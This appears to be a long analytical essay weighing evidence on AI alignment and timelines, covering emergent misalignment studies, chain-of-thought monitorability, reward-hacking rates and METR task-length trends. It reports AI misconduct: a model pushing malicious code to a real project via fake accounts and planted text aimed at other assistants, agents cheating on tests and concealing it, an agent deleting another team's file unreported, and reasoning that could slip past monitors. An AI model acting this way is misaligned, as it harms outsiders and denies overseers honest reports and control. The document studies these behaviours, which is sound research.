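Barnett argues that anyone can get GPT-4's judgement about human values by asking, whereas an AI that merely understands those values might lie about them or stay silent. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected advanced AI to be ignorant of them.

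MIRI's reply is that making an AI care about human values was always the hard part. Soares has written that most of the problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", rather than choosing what to point it at. He recalls people assuming that an AI could learn what humans value by reading Wikipedia, and that "the hard bit is in making it care".

### What the older texts predicted

The older texts support Barnett's first premise better than the reply suggests. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines the Outcome Pump, a device that grants wishes by resetting time until the outcome scores highly. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and the device throws the mother out of the building. Yudkowsky tells the user, "You failed to ask for what you really wanted," and says of the device, "No wish is safe."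 In 2016 Soares wrote that it "would be no easy task" to extract preferences safely from a model of a person. In 2017 he discussed the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

At the time, MIRI also wrote about whether an AI would care about its makers' goals. It warned in its technical agenda that a system "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" would not be enough, because its makers must also build it to pursue them. But in the same passage, it called writing out those intentions in machine-readable form "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks".

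The debate's slogan, "the genie knows but doesn't care", comes from Bensinger's 2013 essay. Barnett points out that Bensinger's genie obeys the objective its programmers wrote, mistakes included, and is indifferent to what they meant. The programmers write that objective while they still understand human values poorly, and by the time the AI understands those values better than they do, it is too late to ask it for help.

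The dispute depends partly on the order in which AI gains abilities. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised another person's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Someone who believed that and then used GPT-4 could conclude that world-controlling AI was close, which shortens timelines, or that language was much easier than it had seemed. In the second case, people can use an AI's grasp of values while they are still designing its successors, which is good news about alignment.

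How much a pessimist should update depends on how likely they thought each obstacle was to be overcome. Suppose someone gave a 30% chance to specifying values in time and, if that worked, a 20% chance to making an AI care about them, for a 6% chance of success overall. If GPT-4 leads them to raise the first estimate to 90% and leave the second at 20%, their chance of success triples to 18%, but their chance of failure is still 82%. Someone who had always put specification at 90% has no reason to update. The quotations above are hard to reconcile with an estimate that high, so Barnett seems right that some update was due. His critics also seem right that a pessimist could make that update and remain pessimistic.

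Critics can also say that ordinary human judgement is too low a standard. An AI that optimises hard for a high score will find the cases where an approximate function differs from real human values. Barnett thinks it is inconsistent to demand more now, because Yudkowsky's essay was about capturing the judgements "you would make". He may be right about the essay, but optimising hard for an approximate function is dangerous regardless of what the essay said.

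Some optimists have since gone further than Barnett. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) describes gaining the ability to convey intentions to a computer as a move "from zero to one", and argues that most pre-2022 thinking about AI risk assumed this was impossible.

### Three claims inside one observation

"Language models understand human values" can mean that a model states those values correctly when asked, that training instils them, or that the model acts on them even to its own disadvantage. An optimist who thinks models absorb values along with language expects all three. A pessimist who thinks models know human values but don't care about them expects correct statements just as strongly, since a system that predicts human text well will learn what people approve of. The two disagree mostly about how models will behave under pressure.

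| Observation | Chance if models absorb values | Chance if models know but don't care | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers moral questions sensibly | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Training good conduct in one area improves conduct in others | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| The model gives up a task it could complete only by doing harm | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |

With these invented figures, sensible answers don't change the credence of someone evenly divided between the two views. If all three observations hold, and they are independent given each view, that person's credence in the optimistic view rises from 50% to 85%. If the model gives sensible answers and its training spreads well, but it does the harm anyway, the credence falls from 50% to 37.5%. An older kind of pessimist, who doubted that anyone could specify values at all, would have put the first figure in the pessimistic column much lower,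 so GPT-4's answers were strong evidence for that person.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published the most discussed evidence on whether training instils values. They took language models trained to be helpful and fine-tuned them (trained them further) to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the models then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

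Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* describes the control experiments that narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not cause misalignment. Neither did training on insecure code when the user in the examples wanted it for a computer security class, so the model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase, it misbehaved on other questions only when the phrase was present. Even the affected models sometimes gave good answers.

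Before publishing, the researchers asked others in the field to rate how surprising a list of possible results would be, and they rated the actual findings highly surprising. Although some commentators said the result was obvious, few people could therefore say that their credences had already allowed for it.

Yudkowsky saw good news in the finding that a little training on one bad habit made a model behave badly in general. He said he would not have predicted it and, two months into the year, called it "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far". He reasoned that the model must have a single internal measure of good and bad that linked good traits together, so that training one would tend to strengthen the others. People might then get more useful work out of AI, such as advances in biotechnology, before it became able to turn on them. The drawback he saw was that if an AI were trained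 not to improve itself, and other pressures overcame that training, it might turn bad in general, "like a rebellious teenager". He also thought the result left the eventual outcome unchanged, called his reading extremely speculative, and warned that a bug or a better explanation could overturn it within a week.

No such bug turned up. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the test on four model families, collecting 240 answers to open-ended questions from each version of a model. Alignment fell in all four families after training on insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used three new datasets to produce small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier ones. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

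Yudkowsky's guess about a single measure of good and bad has also held up fairly well. Soligo (2025) compared models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice and dangerous sports. The pattern of internal activity that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones was much the same in each model, with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Removing one model's pattern from the others made them behave well again. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for models that learned the narrow task without the general bad behaviour. They found none that fitted the training data as well and were clearly better aligned overall, though misalignment varied across questions.

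The link between knowing human values and being disposed to act on them probably comes more from human writing than from companies' alignment work. Evans (2025) reported in a talk that emergent misalignment appears even in models not yet trained on people's preferences. If so, a model learns what counts as good conduct and how to play a good or bad character from the same text. That favours the optimist's view that knowledge and disposition come together, but it also suggests that the disposition is easy to replace.

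Emergent misalignment is easy to induce and easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small amount of further training on correct answers, even from an unrelated field, suppressed it. Such light repairs may not work on other kinds of misalignment, though, and the trigger experiment shows how a repair could seem to work when it hadn't. Qureshi's interview with Evans raises the concern that a model could pass standard safety tests and misbehave only in contexts that no tester thinks to try.

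Soares and Yudkowsky's considered view is less enthusiastic than Yudkowsky's first reaction. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call the result a positive but minor update. They doubt that the model's concept of goodness is accurate enough for a superintelligence to pursue safely, and suggest that it may give too much weight to social consensus. They also think a model can have the concept without being driven by it. In their view, a model that light tuning can push towards virtue or vice is playing a role, and what matters is the machinery that picks the role.

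There are reasons to discount the evidence itself. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual scoring method counts answers it shouldn't, and that a small model fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless data also fails under it. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the objection that nobody trains a real product on such narrow data. These objections don't rule out the effect, but they make its size in commercial models uncertain.

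### The UK AI Security Institute's study

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of AI models by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer, whom it had described as a simulated character, into accepting the code.

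That description left open the possibility of an honest mistake. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode with simulated tools and no internet. Long tasks exceed a model's memory, so the model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers stopped the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 facts to this summary. Each fact suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The researchers let some copies continue the task and asked others direct questions about it.

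After about four facts had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 facts added, it still attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs. In this experiment, its answers about the attack therefore did not help predict whether it would attack.

A plain prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An optimist can say that alignment means doing what developers intend, and that a clear instruction mostly achieved it. But the prohibition added no information about the harm beyond what Mythos 5 had already stated when asked. The model responded to an order rather than to its own judgement, which is close to what people mean by knowing without caring.

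Mythos 5 was the worst case. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also kept attacking in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The setup also favours attacks, because each model inherited a plan already under way and the new facts arrived in a summary, not in an instruction from the user.

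The reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated are the strongest sign that it was not just confused. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed pointed towards simulation, whereas a merely careless reasoner should sometimes err in the other direction. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project. Many human programmers keep such a file, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. In 21%, it cited the match between the project and the theme of the exercise. But Mythos 5 had found the project by searching for that theme, so the match was not evidence about whether the maintainer was real. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that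 let the model finish its task.

They also built 100 new hacking scenarios to see how common such attacks are. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Opus 5 in 1%. Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The drop from Mythos 5 to its successors could reflect better values or better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 suggested it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did this much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

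Other tests were more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like its own earlier ones and found four. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no chance to attack anyone, so the low rate is less reassuring than it seems. The first stage of the search selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, but many of those may not have offered a real opportunity either.

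A year after his post, Barnett restated his view as a claim about behavior: language models usually do what users mean and don't take instructions to literal extremes. That held well for chatbots but holds less well for agents given hard tasks. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Inside AI Policy (2026) that he was seeing much more "genie-like behavior". The same article describes an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class, hacked the gym's system and cancelled someone else's place. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump would have done something similar, but it had no information about what its user wanted, whereas the agent could probably have explained what was wrong with its plan.

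### When understanding adds to the danger

A system that models people well can also persuade or mislead them, as Hinton warned in 2023. Mythos 5's fake accounts are a crude example, since they relied on a guess about how a maintainer reacts when several people seem to want the same change. Mythos 5 also planted text meant to trick other developers' AI assistants.

Mythos 5's reasoning could also mislead overseers unintentionally. Anthropic uses monitors to check a model's reasoning for signs of harm, but it found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident because the model's invalid reasoning made the actions look justified. Barnett had hoped that people could simply ask a model whether an outcome is good, but Mythos 5's answers got worse as it worked, and it called the maintainer simulated more and more often. A second model with no stake in the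 task would be a better judge, provided that it checks the facts itself and doesn't rely on the first model's account.

Suppose that language models' grasp of human values lowers someone's credence that advanced AI will be misaligned from 50% to 30%. Suppose it also raises their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, if AI is misaligned, from 20% to 35%, because a misaligned system with this skill could deceive people better. Their overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI then rises slightly, from 10% to 10.5%, even if they are right that misalignment is less likely.

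### Which belief each finding moves

| Finding | Belief it moves | Route to a catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Models answer moral questions sensibly | Specifying human values is easier than MIRI's older texts implied | Through alignment difficulty, and only for people who had expected specification to be hard |
| Training on insecure code spoils conduct in general, and brief retraining restores it | Training spreads good and bad traits widely, but not deeply | Mainly through how much safe work people can get from AI before it becomes dangerous |
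| Mythos 5 called an attack harmful and attacked anyway | Knowing human values does not ensure acting on them | Direct, and the same whenever powerful AI arrives |
| Invalid reasoning could get past a monitor | Overseers can learn less from a model's reasoning than they hoped | Through loss of control |
| Newer Claude models rarely attacked | Better training or better recognition of tests | None until someone separates the two |

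The table leaves out timelines because, apart from the early arrival of language ability, these findings provide little evidence about dates. Progress in capabilities may still affect what misaligned models do. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack in the 100 scenarios, the main reason in their reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account, rather than the harm. A more capable model with the same values would overcome more of those obstacles. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, with attack rates rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, though 89% of Astra's runs included a statement that its tools were returning made-up results. Someone who thinks obstacles rather than values hold current models back should therefore become more worried on learning that the next model is more capable, even without new evidence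 about its alignment.

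## Reasoning models as joint evidence on timelines and alignment

The models in those tests are reasoning models, which write a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI released a preview of the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 and released its successor, o3, the following spring. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published its method.

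People had asked language models to think step by step for years, but reasoning models are trained differently. A developer takes a model that already predicts text well and gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of attempts that ended in a correct answer more likely, without grading the reasoning that led there.

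*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024, describes the purest version, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned from automatic rewards for correct answers and formatting, with no human-written examples of reasoning. R1-Zero reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with several thousand examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language. Later stages trained the model on a wider range of tasks and rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

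This one method causes rapid gains on hard problems, reasoning that people can read, and models that chase scores. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, saw early results in mid-2023. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalls spending that night at the office with a colleague, taking in the idea that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetimes and wondering how to alert people. The results changed his expectations and alarmed him, though they were not yet much evidence of how such machines would behave.

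### A new route or a one-off gain

Until 2024, most gains in AI came from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pre-training a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5 added another factor of 10, and OpenAI quietly retired the model. Someone who expected AI progress to slow once pre-training stopped producing gains had a decent reason for long timelines, but o1 weakened that reason, which supports shorter timelines.

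The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates that the new training also added only about 1% to the total training cost of the models that the first reasoning models started from. He grants that reinforcement learning has taken systems past human level before, because it doesn't just imitate people.

But Ord thinks most of the early improvement came from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them. He compared two curves that OpenAI published for o1 on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. Using 100 times more computing power for thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. o3's results are roughly consistent with this, as its score rose from 26% to 88% over a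 10,000-fold increase. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

Developers could ignore these poor returns while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total cost by about 9%. If the two cost the same, a tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning already cost as much as pre-training for Grok 4. On 20 October 2025, Ord wrote that he expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before the cheap gains from scaling reinforcement learning ended.

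Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts in its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to solve problems a model can already solve with enough effort. But the data on reinforcement learning are thin, and developers have probably made it more efficient since o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning can also teach models to do tasks they couldn't do with any amount of extra thinking.

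Progress did not slow over the following year. METR assessed that its pace at Anthropic had probably doubled, and guessed that AI's contribution to research was the main reason. So Ord could be right about the cost of reinforcement learning, but anyone who inferred a general slowdown from it was wrong.

Suppose someone in October 2025 gave Ord's view of reinforcement learning a 60% chance of being right. They thought a year of rapid progress had a 25% chance if he was right and a 60% chance if he was wrong. After such a year, their credence in his view falls to 38%. Then they learn that AI sped up the research, and judge that with this help a rapid year had an 80% chance if Ord was right and an 85% chance if he was wrong. Their credence rises back to 59%. They should still have shorter timelines than a year earlier because AI is speeding up research, which has little to do with the returns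 to reinforcement learning.

### What written reasoning reveals

On the optimistic reading, reasoning models let people see what a model is planning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, made this case. Bengio and Kokotajlo co-wrote the paper and Hinton endorsed it, so some of the people most worried about AI accept this good news.

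Their argument depends on how current language models work. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next word, so long reasoning has to pass through the text, which acts as its working memory. The most severe harms, such as sophisticated cyberattacks, probably require long reasoning and would therefore show up in the text. This kind of training also rewards only the final answer, so it does little to make the reasoning look innocent. Models that cheated have often written things like "Let's hack" beforehand.

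Early measurements supported them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 kinds of test to see whether a second system could predict a model's behaviour. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than watching only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

The pessimistic reading is that the reasoning text may leave out what produced the answer. Researchers test this by adding hints to questions and measuring faithfulness as how often the reasoning mentions a hint that changed the model's answer. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

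*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes those results and repeats the test on 12 open-weight models. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on training method and model family than on size.

These rates determine how reassuring a clean chain of thought should be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a hidden influence decided an answer, reads the reasoning and finds no mention of one. If the reasoning never mentions an influence that wasn't there, the likelihood ratio is one minus the faithfulness rate:

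| Faithfulness rate | Source of the rate | Credence in a hidden influence after clean reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Upper limit for learned exploits, Chen and colleagues | 19.7% |
| 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Chen and colleagues | 15.8% |
| 39.7% | Lowest model, Young | 13.1% |
| 89.9% | Highest model, Young | 2.5% |

Clean reasoning is therefore strong evidence when it comes from the best of these models and nearly worthless when it comes from the worst. The rates are rough, since three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

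The hint tests also understate what monitoring could do where it matters most. They use multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer without writing out any reasoning, whereas Korbak and colleagues' argument for monitoring relies on tasks too hard for that. In Young's data, models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only about 28.6% of the time in their final answers, so reading the reasoning reveals far more than reading the answer alone. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than ordinary ones, but not entirely faithful.

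Whether models' reasoning stays monitorable is a separate question, and the evidence has become less encouraging. In 2025 OpenAI found that two of its largest reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability, which rose in the early steps. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that such early gains depend heavily on the training data and that better reasoning performance doesn't imply more transparent reasoning.

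OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. Models with better pre-training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. The researchers measured two stand-ins for monitorability, which they call imperfect, so their forecast is less secure than one based on direct measurement.

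Developers may be able to counteract the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a model's reasoning to retain information about its output, which improved predictions of the model's safety behaviour on three benchmarks. This gives little reason to expect companies to prevent the decline, though, because the training has to compete with their other goals for a model.

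### Training on scores and cheating

A program that checks answers can accept wrong ones, and reinforcement learning will then reinforce the behavior that produced them. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this reward hacking and advises developers to design training tasks carefully to prevent it.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) isolated the effect of the training by comparing four pairs of models from before and after it. In one of their eight settings, a model acts as a salesperson who can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. Cheating rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model. DeepSeek's R1 cheated 56% more often than V3, the model it came from. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which fits with developers training these models heavily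 on code.

Part of the increase reflects greater ability to cheat rather than greater inclination, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. A pessimist can reply that growing ability is the problem, since each new model will be able to cheat in more places.

More capable models don't always cheat more, however. Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that, in a chess test by Palisade Research, o1-preview tried to hack its way past a much stronger chess program in 36% of runs and o3 hacked the game in 88%. But in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend with capability in its hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus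 4.7. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attributes the differences largely to the details of each model's training. AISI also found that models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when asked about it afterwards described it as wrong less than half the time.

The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file another team was using, without reporting it. The figures below for the Claude models and Grok 4.7 come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian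 news report on the tracker.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All these developers use reinforcement learning, so the method alone can't explain a range from under 1% to over 60%. Each company's choices matter a lot, which is good news for anyone who feared that the method makes cheating unavoidable. It also means the tracker can change someone's view of alignment without providing any evidence about when powerful AI will arrive.

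The low scores are less reassuring about how a model will behave elsewhere. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on the tempting task described earlier, compared with 4.1% here. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, in which cheating rates varied just as widely with the situation. When agents heard that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated at the first opportunity. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents, only 2% of those without a cheating neighbour cheated.

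### Which way the correlation runs

| Feature of reasoning models | Belief it bears on | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains for little extra training cost | Powerful AI will arrive soon | More likely |
| Poor returns once reinforcement learning is a large cost | Powerful AI will arrive soon | Less likely, unless something else speeds up progress |
| Reasoning that people can read | People will notice misaligned behaviour in time | More likely |
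| Reasoning that omits real influences, or becomes harder to monitor | People will notice misaligned behaviour in time | Less likely |
| Rewards for passing automatic checks | AI systems will pursue goals their developers didn't intend | More likely |
| Very low cheating rates at some companies | AI systems will pursue goals their developers didn't intend | Less likely, if the rates hold outside tests |

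Suppose reasoning models lead three people to raise their credence in powerful AI within ten years from 30% to 50%. All three had given such AI a 30% chance of having dangerous goals, and a 50% chance that people would fail to notice in time if it did. They therefore put the chance of catastrophe from such AI at 15%, whenever it arrives. The first person is struck mainly by the models' cheating and raises the chance of dangerous goals to 40%, which makes the chance of catastrophe 20%. The second is struck mainly by their readable reasoning and lowers the chance of failing to notice to 35%, which makes it 10.5%. The third makes both changes and gets 14%.

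Their timelines moved identically, and none of them made an arithmetic mistake. If OpenAI's November study then persuades the third person to raise the 35% to 45%, the result is 18%, which is higher than before reasoning models existed, even though that person's timelines have not changed further.

The correlation also depends on where future gains come from. If they come mostly from longer thinking, as Ord expects, progress will be expensive and the reasoning will be long and relatively easy to monitor. If they come from better pre-training, progress may be faster and models may write down less of their reasoning. Someone unsure which will happen should therefore associate shorter timelines with greater danger, even if they think the arrival of reasoning models was good for safety overall.

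Companies have some control over how easy their models are to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can nearly match a larger one that thinks briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to run, an extra cost that OpenAI's researchers call a "monitorability tax". A company can more easily accept this cost if it believes its rivals are months behind than if it believes they are about to overtake it.

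## Task-length measurements as evidence for timelines and loss of control

Reinforcement learning has improved AI models most at work that a program can check, and the best-known measure of progress at such work is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long skilled humans take. People cite the rapid growth of time horizons as evidence that powerful AI will arrive soon and that humans could lose control of it. Both inferences need assumptions about how AI research works, and the second also needs an assumption about what AI systems would try to do, which time horizons don't measure.

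### How METR computes a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), which used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours. A program scores every attempt.

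METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. It drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. Where METR has no reliable human time, it usually uses an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated and re-score those runs.

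The next step fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve says that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 3.2-hour tasks, and 12% of tasks that take a working month (167 hours).

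A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

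### Three rates of growth

In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks, with about twice as many lasting eight hours or more as the previous version. On the new task set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old one. Since 2024 it had doubled every 89 days on the new set.

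By May 2026 the best models had nearly outgrown this suite too, and METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

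Going from 16 hours to a 167-hour month takes about 3.4 doublings. The time this needs depends heavily on which trend continues:

| Trend | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, as of March 2025 | About 7 months | 24 months |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 15 months |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 10 months |

If a model reached 16 hours in May 2026, models would reach month-long tasks in spring 2028 at the slowest of these rates and in early spring 2027 at the fastest. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that this would happen between late 2028 and early 2031.

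### From longer tasks to shorter timelines

The argument about timelines is that AI able to finish month-long software projects could do much of the coding in AI research, which would speed up research and bring more powerful AI sooner. The task-length measurements alone don't establish either step. A METR note published after the 2025 paper warns that an AI with a given horizon can't simply take over all shorter tasks. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds more than 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because failures on longer tasks are probably more complicated and take people longer to fix.

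METR has started measuring the first step more directly. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models save researchers time, but the task had a clear numerical target, which suits AI. The pilot also compared only two models, so it can't show how much time either saves compared with working without AI.

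The results on judgement are relevant to the second step. If checkable work takes up 70% of a researcher's time and AI does all of it instantly, the researcher gets 3.3 times as much done, and longer horizons on checkable tasks can't raise that figure. Even so, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that help with checkable work already matters a lot.

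How much a new task-length measurement should change someone's timelines depends on what they expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, but GPT-5 fell far short of 8 hours. GPT-5 was therefore evidence for faster progress than the historical trend, but against the fastest scenario.

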